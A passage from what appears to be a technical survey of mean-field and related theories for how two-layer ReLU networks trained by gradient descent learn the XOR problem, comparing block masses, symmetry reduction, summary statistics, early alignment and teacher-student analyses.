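v(w, a; ρ) = ( a E[y g(x) x 1{w·x > 0}], E[y g(x) σ(w·x)] ),

where the first entry moves w and the second moves a. The other neurons matter only through the sample weight g(x), which depends on the output f(x).

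To find how ρ changes, take any smooth function φ(w, a) that vanishes far from the origin and follow its average over the neurons. Each neuron's value of φ changes at the rate ∇φ·v, so

d/dt ∫ φ dρ = ∫ ∇φ·v dρ.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ onto the product ρv. Because the result holds for every φ,

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv).

This is the continuity equation, which also describes a fluid that is neither created nor destroyed. The density at a point falls when more neurons leave than arrive. The equation is nonlinear because v depends on ρ.

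*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) shows that a finite network obeys the same equation if ρ consists of m equal spikes. So under exact gradient flow, width matters only through the starting distribution.

This description is useful mainly because f is linear in ρ. Mixing two distributions half and half gives the average of their outputs, so the logistic loss is convex in ρ even though it is not convex in the weights. The loss's convexity in the four block masses, which explained why they tend to balance, is a special case.

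Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent follows the solution of this equation over a fixed training time if the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved that, under some regularity conditions, if the neurons initially cover every direction and their distribution converges, the limit is a global minimum of the loss. In a network with an empty block, the neurons don't cover every direction, which fits the failures of narrow networks on XOR.

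The second condition fails in Gaussian XOR, where N grows without limit and the distribution never converges. Chizat and Bach treated the logistic loss separately in 2020 by studying the direction in which the network grows. None of these theorems gives the training time.

### From a cloud to four rays

Early in training the continuity equation has a simple solution that shows the groups forming. Project the weight vectors onto the plane of the signal directions. At the start they form a round, nearly Gaussian cloud with standard deviation θ/√d. While the output is small, the velocity of a neuron with positive a is about 0.254 times its component along μ1, minus 0.254 times its component along μ2. The flow stretches the cloud in one direction and squeezes it in the other. After a training time t, the cloud of positive neurons has standard deviation

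- (θ/√d)·e^(0.254t) along μ1, and
- (θ/√d)·e^(−0.254t) along μ2.

The cloud of negative neurons does the opposite, so the two clouds form a cross with four arms. Under the exact flow, at time t = (log d)/(2 × 0.254), or about 2 log d, the arms have length θ and each cloud is d times longer than it is wide. For d = 600 this takes about 12.6 units of time, or 1,260 steps of size 0.01. In real training, batch noise leaves the arms somewhat thicker.

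Next, the output weights start to grow along with the signal. In the full space of pairs (w, a), the distribution approaches four rays from the origin along (μ1, 1), (−μ1, 1), (μ2, −1) and (−μ2, −1), with a quarter of the neurons on each. A neuron that starts with 1% of the typical signal component reaches its ray about 18 time units later than a typical neuron.

Neurons on the same ray remain spread out in size, but |a| and s grow by the same percentage for all of them, so the density stretches without changing shape. One number per ray, the block's total contribution to the output, is then enough to describe the density. This reduces the partial differential equation in d + 1 dimensions to four ordinary differential equations, or to one if the blocks are balanced.

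### Why errors grow with training time

To use the limit for a real network, we need to know how far the two drift apart. The standard proof pairs each real neuron with a twin that starts at the same point and moves with the velocity of the infinite network. Let Δ be the largest gap between a neuron and its twin, let ε bound the errors from finite width and finite batches, and let K bound how sharply the velocity changes when neurons move. Then

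dΔ/dt ≤ KΔ + ε, and therefore Δ ≤ (ε/K)(e^(KT) − 1)

after a training time T. This is a Grönwall bound. If T is a constant, a modest increase in width makes the gap as small as we like. If T is c·log d, the factor e^(KT) equals d^(cK).

Abbe and colleagues (2022) identified a class of targets for which the hidden layer needs only constant training time. For these targets, the network can find one relevant coordinate first and use it to find the next. XOR is outside this class because neither x1 nor x2 is useful alone. On XOR, the neurons start near a saddle point of the loss and need time of order log d to leave it. According to Glasgow, this is why the mean-field approach cannot be applied directly to XOR.

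The Grönwall bound is loose for Gaussian XOR because a single K has to cover every possible neuron. Under the linearised loss, a neuron with positive a and |a| = ‖w‖ that lies in the signal plane, just on the μ2 side of halfway between μ1 and μ2, separates from some of its neighbours at a rate of about 0.65. So K is at least 0.65, and over 2 log d units of time the bound allows errors to grow by a factor of about d^1.27, while the signal grows only by d^0.5. Keeping the error bound below the signal would then require on the order of d^2.5 samples, more than a kernel method needs. But almost no neuron is in that position early in training, because nearly all of each weight vector lies outside the plane.

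### Comparing the error with the signal

Braun and Imaizumi avoid this loss by using the infinite-width limit only while the network's output is small. With the linearised loss, g(x) = 1, so v no longer depends on ρ and the continuity equation becomes linear. The twins are then independent samples from the limiting distribution, so the only error from finite width is the sampling error calculated earlier for the blocks.

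Measuring the gap between real neurons and their twins relative to the block mass cancels the exponential factor in the long first stage. A Grönwall bound is needed only for the short second stage, where it increases the error bound by just a power of log d. Averaging over a block also helps, because a few badly placed neurons can make a bound on the largest gap useless but hardly affect the average.

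*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) had made a similar comparison for a different target, an unknown even polynomial of degree four in a single projection q·x. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, the activation is also a quartic polynomial, every weight vector has length 1, and the output weights are fixed. Because the infinite network is symmetric around q, the neurons' components along q are enough to describe the whole distribution.

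In the first phase nearly all of these components grow by the same factor, about √d up to logarithms. Mahankali and colleagues bound the gap between real and infinite networks in terms of this growth. They stress that even an extra constant factor in the growth rate of the gap would multiply the number of samples needed by a power of d.

Their network reaches a small error in time of order log d, with about d^3.1 samples and d^4.05 neurons. Kernel methods with a rotation-invariant kernel need nearly d^4 samples. This was an advance for unmodified gradient descent, though d^3.1 is far more than the order d samples that suffice for XOR.

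The later phases look quite different from XOR, where the neurons must collapse onto the four directions. To represent the unknown polynomial, the neurons must keep a range of angles to q, and training could stall if they all collapsed onto one angle. The proof therefore tracks a transformed distance between pairs of neurons and shows, for one of its two cases, that this distance keeps increasing.

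### Longer training times

Some targets take much longer than log d to learn. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) ask when a network of polynomial width stays close to its mean-field limit for a time that is a power of d. "Propagation of chaos" means that many interacting particles that start independent remain nearly independent.

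They write the gap Δ_i of neuron i as the solution of

dΔ_i/dt ≈ D_i Δ_i − (average over j of H_ij Δ_j) + ε_i.

The matrix D_i describes how the velocity of neuron i changes with its own position, and H_ij describes the effect of neuron j. D_i can amplify a gap. H_ij usually reduces the error, because the other neurons compensate for a shift in the output, but it can also pass errors from one neuron to another. A neuron's gap might grow as the neuron leaves the saddle and then disturb a second neuron, whose gap grows when it leaves later, and so on. The total error could then become exponentially large even though no single neuron amplifies it by more than a power of d.

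The first term is fairly harmless near a saddle. Suppose the target first correlates with the input at order k, and let α be a neuron's alignment with the target direction. While α is small, it grows at a rate proportional to α^(k−1). The sensitivity of that rate to α is (k−1)α^(k−2), or (k−1)/α times the rate itself, so when α grows slowly, its growth rate is also insensitive to errors in α. Integrating over time shows that an error grows by at most about (α_t/α_s)^(k−1) between times s and t.

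For XOR, k = 2 and the bound becomes α_t/α_s, the growth of the signal. The block argument uses this cancellation.

The theorem requires an even target and k ≥ 4. For a single-direction target that matches the activation, training takes time of order d^((k−2)/2), and the theorem guarantees a good approximation with at least d^(11k) samples and d^(13k) neurons. At k = 4 these are d^44 and d^52, so the result shows only that polynomial width is enough in principle.

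Glasgow and colleagues explain why their conditions exclude k = 2. The conditions require the average sensitivity of neurons far from the target to be at most of order 1/T, which holds when the neurons leave the saddle at widely spread times. At k = 2 they all leave at roughly the same time, so the average is of order one. Glasgow and colleagues believe a refined condition would fix this. They also worry about neurons that start exponentially close to the saddle, but these matter only if training lasts for a power of d, and on XOR the network leaves the saddle in time of order log d.

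The XOR network also differs from theirs in that it uses the logistic loss instead of the squared loss, its ReLU activation is not smooth, and its weights can grow without limit. Glasgow and colleagues show that unbounded weights can make the mean-field approximation fail when k > 2. In an infinite network, a tiny fraction of neurons, about exp(−d^((k−2)/k)), start well aligned. If weights can grow freely, these neurons come to dominate, and the infinite network learns in time d^((k−2)/k), before a typical neuron has moved. A network of polynomial width has no such neurons, so it does not learn this way.

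A short calculation suggests that XOR avoids this problem. A neuron's final contribution scales as its starting signal to the power 1.3. Neurons that start at κ times θ/√d therefore supply a share of the block mass proportional to κ^1.3·e^(−κ²/2), which peaks at κ ≈ 1.1. Most of this mass comes from neurons with typical starting signals, and a network of moderate width has many of them.

Glasgow and colleagues also ran simulations that go beyond the theorem, looking for a target on which the approximation fails, and found none. They trained networks on several targets, including the product of four ±1 coordinates in 32 dimensions, and compared each network with a much wider one that contained the same initial neurons. In every case, the squared difference in output fell at least as fast as 1/m as the width m increased from 4,096, the smallest they tested. The four-coordinate product is related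 to XOR, but it violates their symmetry assumption and no theorem covers it.

### Adding noise to the gradient

Another way to control long training is mean-field Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every update and penalises large weights. The noise adds a diffusion term λ∇²ρ to the continuity equation, where λ sets the noise level. Training then minimises the penalised loss minus λ times the entropy of ρ. This objective is strictly convex in ρ, so it has exactly one minimum, and the distribution approaches it exponentially fast from any reasonable start.

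For Boolean XOR, a quarter turn combined with a change of sign leaves the average objective unchanged, so it must also leave the unique minimum unchanged. The four groups therefore end with equal weight whatever the initialization. The diffusion blurs each group from a sharp ray into a smooth peak. Noise can also move neurons into an empty block, which plain gradient descent cannot do.

The drawback of mean-field Langevin dynamics is its speed. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues, in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023), applied the method to k-sparse parity, where the label is the sign of a product of k coordinates. Boolean XOR is the case k = 2. With n samples in d dimensions, the classification error is of order d/n for any fixed k, up to logarithms, whereas kernel methods need on the order of d^k samples. When n reaches order d², the error falls exponentially in √n/d.

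But both the width and the number of steps are of order e^(O(d)). At d = 600, e^d alone is about 10^260.

The exponential comes from the distribution's convergence rate, which depends on a constant that can be as small as exp(−c/λ) because neurons may have to cross barriers in the loss through noise alone. Suzuki and colleagues remove the dependence on λ by starting with strong noise and halving it in rounds. A factor exp(−c·R) remains, where R measures how far a distribution that solves the task is from the Gaussian that minimises the penalty. Their inputs have entries ±1/√d, so a neuron needs weights of order √d on the relevant coordinates to respond strongly, which makes R of order d.

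The table compares results for Boolean XOR in which the number of samples required is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Telgarsky (2023) analysed wide networks whose neurons rotate only a little.

| Result | Training | Width | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | mean-field gradient flow | infinite | no bound |
| Chizat and Bach (2020) | mean-field gradient flow | infinite | no bound |
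| Telgarsky (2023) | gradient flow | about d^d | no bound |
| Suzuki and colleagues | noisy gradient descent | e^(O(d)) | e^(O(d)) |
| Glasgow | minibatch gradient descent | a power of log d | a power of log d |

Glasgow's proof is specific to XOR, while the proof by Suzuki and colleagues covers all sparse parities with a single argument. The latter proof does not extend to Gaussian XOR because it requires a network that classifies almost every input with a fixed margin, and a network with continuous output cannot do this when the two classes touch.

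Later work needs fewer samples when the data are favourable. Nitanda et al., in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, let the input coordinates have different sizes and prove that fewer samples and a smaller width suffice for sparse parity when the large coordinates determine the label. For functions of a few projections of the input, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, replace d with an effective dimension that can be much smaller, and the number of samples grows almost linearly with it. Glasgow and colleagues list this last result among those whose running time can still be exponential.

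### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) uses "mean field" in a different sense. It models a finite network trained with noise by letting each neuron respond to the average effect of the others, and solves for that average self-consistently. On sparse parity, the basic model predicts roughly when learning starts, but it makes the transition too gradual and overestimates the error afterwards. Adding parameters for how strongly the weights favour each input coordinate brings the predictions close to the trained networks. The extended model also reproduces a range of moderate noise in which networks learn from fewer samples. The paper checks the model against experiments but does not prove bounds on width or training time.

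*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) also studies the noisy dynamics and formally defines feature learning for regression. Under this definition, LASSO, a linear method that sets most coefficients to zero, also learns features if it finds the right ones. The paper's regression setting does not include the XOR classification problem.

Those of these mean-field results that cover XOR treat the Boolean version, and they either need infinite or exponential width or leave the training time open. Of the arguments here for Gaussian inputs, only the block argument connects the infinite-width limit to a network of polynomial width, and it uses that limit only for the early phase.

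## Symmetry reduction, summary statistics and early alignment

Braun and Imaizumi describe a clustering network by its four block masses. Other theorists reduce such networks by using the symmetries of the task, following a fixed list of inner products between weight vectors, or studying the neurons' directions while their weights are still small.

### Symmetry reduction

Hajjar and Chizat proved that gradient flow in an infinitely wide network preserves any rotation or reflection symmetry of the input distribution that either keeps every label or flips every label.

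If the distribution of neurons starts symmetric, it stays symmetric, because the mean-field equation has only one solution from a given start. Suppose we replace every neuron (a, w) with (a, Tw) if T keeps the labels, or with (−a, Tw) if T flips them. Since T preserves inner products, the new network's output at Tx equals the old network's output at x, with the sign reversed if T flips the labels. The transformed distribution of neurons therefore also solves the equation. If the map leaves the random start unchanged, both solutions begin at the same point and are equal at all times. When T flips the labels, the loss must also treat the two classes alike, as the logistic and squared losses do.

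The quarter turn behind the block argument is one such symmetry. In the signal plane, Gaussian XOR has the eight symmetries of a square. Four keep the labels: the identity, the half turn, and the reflections that change the sign of μ1·x or of μ2·x. The other four flip the labels: the two quarter turns, and the reflections that change the sign of x1 or of x2.

The reflection that changes the sign of μ2·x nearly cancels the push on a heavy neuron's opposing component. For a neuron pointing exactly along μ1, the cancellation is exact even when the output is large, so the signal directions stay fixed.

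Any rotation of the d − 2 irrelevant coordinates is also a symmetry, so the direction of a neuron's noise component makes no difference. Hajjar and Chizat use this to reduce the number of variables in the equation. For XOR, two angles are enough to describe a neuron's direction, the angle between w and the signal plane and the angle of w's projection within that plane. Because of the eight symmetries, we only need to follow neurons with a > 0 whose projection lies between μ1 and μ2. This reduces a density over d + 1 dimensions to one over two angles, each between 0 and 90 degrees.

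A neuron's size matters only through the mass |a|‖w‖ that it adds to its direction. For positive neurons, the mass at direction u grows at the rate 2g(u), where g(u) is the average of y·g(x)·σ(u·x), and drifts towards directions with larger g(u). At u = μ1, g(u) is the average margin. If all the mass sits at the four signal directions, the equation becomes the growth law dN/dt = 2gN. Hajjar and Chizat prove the reduction for inputs on a sphere and expect it to hold for other rotationally symmetric distributions, which would include the Gaussian.

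#### What symmetry leaves open

Symmetry guarantees that the blocks have equal mass but does not explain why neurons gather into them, because the random initialization already has all eight symmetries while its neurons are spread evenly in every direction.

Hajjar and Chizat encountered this gap. Their target was the length of the input's projection onto a subspace, which reduces the dynamics to one angle. They expected the positive neurons to turn into the subspace and the negative ones to lose their influence. In a simulation with 1,024 neurons, 30 dimensions and a 5-dimensional subspace, the positive mass gathered near the subspace and the negative mass nearly perpendicular to it. The total masses approached their expected values and then slowly drifted away, though this drift may be an artefact of finite width and step size. Hajjar and Chizat left the proof of convergence open.

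For XOR, the block argument provides the missing estimate of how fast the signal grows. It also applies at finite width, where the symmetry holds only approximately.

#### Odd targets

Symmetry can also show that a network will fail. Suppose every label changes sign when x becomes −x. The output of an infinitely wide network without offsets then satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) throughout training. Because σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, this means the network always computes a linear function. For the squared loss, Hajjar and Chizat prove that the network converges exponentially fast to the best linear predictor.

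This applies to the sinusoidal rule sgn(x2 − sin x1) that Braun and Imaizumi tried, since both x2 and sin x1 change sign with x. Because the network has no offsets, its boundary can only consist of straight rays. In the infinite-width limit, the symmetry also forces the boundary to be a single straight line throughout training.

### Summary statistics

The second method keeps the number of neurons fixed and lets the input dimension grow. Ben Arous and colleagues trace it to work by Saad and Solla in 1995. It uses a few functions of the weights, called summary statistics, whose evolution depends only on their own current values. One can then solve equations for these functions without tracking the individual weights.

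For a network of m neurons on XOR, the statistics are

- the output weight a_i of each neuron,
- its overlaps w_i·μ1 and w_i·μ2 with the signal directions, and
- the inner product R_ij of the noise components of neurons i and j, for every pair with i ≤ j.

That makes 3m + m(m + 1)/2 = 4m + m(m − 1)/2 numbers. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* uses this list for XOR cluster data, with the cloud centres in place of μ1 and μ2.

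The list is also enough for Gaussian XOR. The label depends on μ1·x and μ2·x, and the output depends on the products w_i·x. For a Gaussian input, these m + 2 numbers are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps determine their covariance. The expected loss and the expected change in every overlap therefore depend only on the overlaps.

The number of summary statistics grows from 22 for four neurons to 81,400 for 400 neurons. In 600 dimensions, the 400-neuron network has 240,400 weights, so the reduction is modest. Beyond about 2d neurons, there are more overlaps than weights. Block masses are a much coarser description, and they suffice only after the neurons have aligned.

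#### The critical step size

In fixed dimension, stochastic gradient descent with small steps follows the exact gradient flow. In high dimension, it can deviate from that flow even when the steps shrink, as we can see from R_ij.

When each step uses one sample x and has size δ, each active neuron adds a multiple of x to its weight vector. R_ij therefore changes by a term of order δ and another of order δ²·a_i·a_j·‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about d, the two terms are comparable when δ is of order 1/d. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* calls this the critical scaling and the second term the population corrector. With much smaller steps, the corrector vanishes and the statistics follow the gradient flow.

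Using a batch of V samples divides the corrector by V, so the quantity to compare with 1 is c = ηd/V. If the 82,000 in Braun and Imaizumi's main simulation is the batch size, c is about 0.00007. In their theorem, c also vanishes as d grows. The block argument can therefore use the exact gradient as its reference, because their network trains far below the critical scaling.

The value of c also determines whether the random start fixes a neuron's direction. Under the linearised loss, batch noise in the early stage is equivalent to shifting a neuron's initial signal component by a random amount of about √c times its typical size. A calculation from this gives the share of neurons that end up along the direction opposite to the one they started towards:

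| Setting | c | Neurons that switch sides |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.00007 | about 0.3% |
| One sample per step, step size 0.1/d | 0.1 | about 10% |

The neurons that switch in the main simulation start with almost no signal and contribute almost nothing to the output. With the larger c, sorting neurons into blocks before training would be much less accurate.

#### Leaving the starting point

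The limit theorem describes training for a fixed number of time units, each lasting 1/δ steps, as d goes to infinity. A randomly initialized neuron's overlaps with μ1 and μ2 are of order 1/√d, so they are zero in the limit. Because of the half-turn symmetry, a Gaussian XOR network whose signal overlaps start at zero keeps them there. The limiting equations therefore describe how the network learns XOR only from a warm start, where neurons already overlap with the signal. Real networks escape from near-zero overlap in a time of order log d, which exceeds any fixed number of time units when d is large enough.

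The theorem can also describe the escape if one magnifies the small overlaps by √d. The paper does this for a simpler problem, in which gradient descent looks for a hidden direction v in noisy matrices with signal strength λ. The magnified overlap M with v then approximately follows

dM = 4(λ − 1)M dt + 2√2 dB,

where B is random Brownian motion. Above λ = 1 the overlap grows exponentially and below it the overlap keeps returning to zero. By joining such descriptions at successive scales, the authors expect to show that the search takes of order d log d steps when λ > 1. Early training on Gaussian XOR has the same form, with exponential growth at the rate 0.254 plus noise.

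One advantage of summary statistics over block masses is that they track every neuron, so they also cover runs that never reach four balanced groups. For four neurons on XOR cluster data with vanishing noise, the limiting equations have 39 connected sets of resting points. Only 24 are stable, one for each way to match the four neurons to the four centres. The other 15 include the bad classifiers with missing groups.

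### Early alignment

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, noticed that neurons with very small initial weights turn toward a few directions before the loss falls much. They trained 200 neurons on five points on a line and usually got the simple interpolation that joins the points with straight segments. With larger initial weights, the same network produced a more complicated curve.

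#### Why neurons turn before they grow

While the output is close to zero, each neuron responds only to the data. Let D(w) be the average of y·x over all inputs, counting those that do not activate the neuron as zero. If |a| = ‖w‖, the direction u = w/‖w‖ of a positive neuron and its length follow

du/dt = D(u) − (u·D(u)) u and d(log ‖w‖)/dt = u·D(u).

For a negative neuron both right-hand sides change sign. The first equation does not contain ‖w‖, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. Under the second equation the length grows only exponentially, so a neuron that starts with length λ needs a time proportional to log(1/λ) to reach length 1. For small enough λ, the neuron finishes turning before it reaches that length.

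The turning is gradient ascent or descent on the function

G(u) = u·D(u) = E[y σ(u·x)]

over unit vectors u. Positive neurons climb to its maxima and negative neurons descend to its minima, which Maennel and colleagues call extremal vectors. A finite training set has only finitely many, whatever the width of the network. They proved that as λ goes to zero, gradient descent can reach only finitely many functions. A small network with at most one neuron per extremal vector can represent each of them.

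For Gaussian XOR we can calculate G exactly in the signal plane. At an angle φ of up to 45 degrees from μ1 or −μ1,

G = (√2 cos φ − 1)/√(2π),

and the values around ±μ2 are the negatives of these. G has two maxima of 0.165 at ±μ1 and two minima of −0.165 at ±μ2, which are the four block directions. The value 0.165 is also the average margin at N = 0, as it should be.

#### XOR starts near a saddle

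Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, made this account rigorous for finite λ. The neurons stay small for a time of order log(1/λ), by the end of which nearly every neuron either points along an extremal vector or is inactive on all the data. The required λ does not depend on the width, but its dependence on the number of samples and the dimension is unknown.

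The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points. Boursier and Flammarion list Glasgow's Boolean problem as meeting this condition, with four extremal vectors. Their definition of an extremal vector excludes directions where D is zero. In Gaussian XOR with the exact gradient, D is zero for every w perpendicular to the signal plane. Each of these directions is a saddle of G in the ordinary sense, since G rises towards ±μ1 and falls towards ±μ2. A random neuron in d dimensions starts within about 1/√d of one of these directions.

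In the usual picture, alignment takes a fixed time and growth takes longer as λ shrinks. In XOR, alignment takes about 2 log d because the neurons leave the saddle slowly, and they hardly grow while they are near it because their growth rate G is nearly zero there. Growth then takes time of order log(1/θ), which is only of order log log d in Braun and Imaizumi's theorem. Alignment therefore comes first in XOR mainly because of the saddle, and θ only has to be small enough to keep the output negligible until alignment ends. At the simulated settings of d = 600 and θ = 0.01, growth still takes longer than alignment, which accounts for about 13 of the 47 time units before N reaches 1.

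#### When the groups appear

Maennel and colleagues also found that neurons grow at a rate proportional to the length of D at their extremal vector, so groups with a longer D become important sooner. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) bases a general model of two-layer training on a similar pattern, in which the loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops and the network learns a new feature at each drop.

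The quarter-turn symmetry of Gaussian XOR gives all four extremal vectors the same length, so the four groups should emerge together. With unequal variances, they should emerge at different times. When the variance is 5 along μ1 and 1 along the other directions, G is 0.74 at ±μ1 and 0.07 at ±μ2. Positive neurons then grow quickly, while negative neurons turn towards ±μ2 but shrink slightly. The negative neurons can grow only after the positive ones have pushed the output up and inputs with label −1 have gained weight. This may explain part of the disorder that Braun and Imaizumi saw in their anisotropic experiment, though they do not report the order in which the groups appeared.

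#### How alignment can hurt

Alignment can discard a direction that the network later needs. Boursier and Flammarion give a regression example with three points near −1, 0 and 1 on a line, whose targets are near 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons with offsets can fit these points. But the problem has a single extremal vector, so all the positive neurons that respond to the data turn towards it and behave as one neuron. Adding a negative neuron in any direction would then raise the loss. No matter how many neurons the network has, training converges to the best straight-line fit, which is roughly constant at 2/3.

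Infinite width does not help here, but in XOR it removes the risk of an empty block. The four directions an XOR network needs are all extremal vectors, so alignment loses none of them as long as every block has a neuron.

#### How small the start must be

Another line of work studies how the same clustering, known there as condensation, depends on the initial scale. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) sorts networks by how much the input weights change relative to their starting size as the width grows. The relative change tends to zero in the linear regime, stays finite in the critical regime, and grows without limit in the condensed regime, where the active neurons end up at a few separate orientations.

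With a fixed θ, the XOR network has a finite relative change at infinite width, so it belongs to the critical regime. The distinction between regimes is less sharp in practice, because a typical neuron in the main simulation grows from length 0.01 to about 2 by the time N reaches 1.

*Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to the directions on which neurons condense at the start of training. Condensation also occurs with activations other than ReLU. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), 1,000 tanh neurons trained to fit a tanh curve gather more tightly around one pair of opposite directions when the initial weights are smaller.

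Neurons can also form groups from large initial weights if the network is trained with weight decay. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares three runs on a four-point regression task. The run with small initial weights and no decay ended with two main groups of neurons, as did the run with large initial weights and a decay of 0.001. The large-weight run with decay fitted the data within a few hundred updates but condensed much later. The run with large initial weights and no decay fitted the data but never condensed. Groups that form after the data is fitted need a different explanation, since the early-alignment equations hold only while the output is near zero. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending those equations to deeper networks also seems to be a wide open problem.

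Early alignment determines the directions of the groups but not their masses. In an example with 50 neurons in two dimensions from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), the neurons first line up with one of two data directions or become inactive. Their lengths grow and the loss falls only after that. In XOR, the balance between groups depends on how this growth in length begins and on the pull between blocks once the output is no longer small.

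### Grouping around teacher neurons

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, study what happens to group sizes in a regression problem. The target is a sum of k ReLU neurons, called teachers:

f*(x) = σ(v_1·x) + … + σ(v_k·x).

A student network of m ≥ k neurons, also summed with output weights of 1, learns the target function from Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent minimises the exact expected squared loss. Both m and k stay fixed as d grows.

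The theorem assumes that the teachers are orthogonal and equally long. It also assumes that every student starts at an angle clearly below 90 degrees to one teacher and nearly perpendicular to the rest, a condition called weak recovery, and that each teacher starts with between m/(3k) and 3m/k students. Weak recovery is a strong assumption because a random vector in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to every teacher. Assuming it leaves out the search that takes up most of early training on XOR.

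#### Three stages and the T⁻³ rate

1. **Alignment.** Each student turns towards its teacher until the angle is at most 4ε₁, where ε₁ is a small constant. The students stay short, and their lengths along their teachers differ by a factor of at most 2.
2. **Tangential growth.** The students lengthen along their teachers. For each teacher, the gap between its length and the combined length of its students shrinks geometrically, over a time of order log(1/ε₂)/η for a second small constant ε₂.
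3. **Local convergence.** After T further steps, the loss is at most of order k¹²‖v‖²/(η³T³), where ‖v‖ is the length of a teacher.

The cubic rate comes from a lower bound on the gradient. If the gradient's squared length is at least a constant multiple of L^(4/3), where L is the loss, then L^(−1/3) increases at least linearly with time T, so L falls at least as fast as T⁻³.

The simulations use 100 dimensions, 2 or 4 teachers and 12 to 40 students. The students end up aligned with their teachers, and the paper compares the loss with a 1/T³ line. More teachers slow the process, and more students shorten the first two stages.

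#### A problem with the alignment stage

The claim that students turn straight towards their own teachers appears to be wrong when there is more than one teacher. Suppose there are two teachers of length 1, and a very short student points exactly along the first. While the network's output is negligible, the force on the student is E[f*(x)·x·1{w·x > 0}]. Its component is 0.66 along the student's own teacher and 0.25 along the other, so the student turns away from its own teacher.

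For Gaussian XOR, the function G is 0.66 at each teacher and 0.76 halfway between them, so small students should first move toward the midpoint. This sideways pull continues in the second stage until the students have fitted the other teacher. The simulated students do end up along separate teachers, so they probably separate later, after fitting what the teachers have in common. The T⁻³ rate concerns a network already close to a solution, so the problem affects the proof that training gets there, not the rate itself.

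XOR avoids this difficulty because changing the sign of μ2·x does not change the labels, whereas changing the sign of v_2·x in the regression problem changes the target.

#### What "balanced" means

Zhu and colleagues call a network balanced when students of the same teacher have similar lengths. If a teacher v has n students, each ends with a length between ‖v‖/(4n) and 4‖v‖/n, so two students of one teacher can differ by up to a factor of 16. Braun and Imaizumi define balance by comparing whole blocks, and neurons within a block can have very different sizes.

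The difference arises because the students' output weights are fixed during training, so students that share a teacher grow by equal amounts rather than by equal percentages, as the XOR neurons do. Any variation in their tiny initial lengths therefore soon stops mattering.

The totals are also equal for different reasons in the two problems. In the regression problem, the students of each teacher must add up to the teacher's length, and the teachers are assumed to be equally long. In XOR, no target fixes the totals, which keep growing. They agree because the start is symmetric and the loss pulls them together.

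In the regression problem, averages within groups can also be misleading, as they are in the unbalance level U. Four students that share a teacher of length 5 have an average length of 1.25, while eight have an average of 0.625, although the total is 5 in both cases.

Boursier and Flammarion use "balancedness" for yet another property, the lasting match between |a| and ‖w‖ in a single neuron.

### The tools side by side

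In the table, m is the number of neurons and a time unit is 1/η steps, where η is the step size.

| Tool | Variables tracked | Width | Time horizon | What it gives for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron blocks | Four block masses, or one if they are equal | Polynomial in d | About log d time units | Four nearly equal groups and a small loss, although the proof of later balance looks incomplete |
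| Mean-field equation | A density over d + 1 dimensions | Infinite | Unlimited, but a general finite-width error bound grows exponentially with time | The whole population of neurons, without a bound on training time |
| Symmetry reduction | A density over two angles | Infinite | Unlimited | Exactly equal group masses, but no proof that neurons gather |
| Summary statistics | 4m + m(m − 1)/2 overlaps | Fixed while d grows | A fixed number of time units | The path of every neuron from a warm start, including runs that miss a group |
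| Early alignment | The direction of each neuron | Any | While the output is near zero | The four directions, but not the masses |
| Teacher–student analysis | Student lengths and angles to the teachers | Fixed | Until convergence, from partly aligned students | No direct result, since it treats regression |
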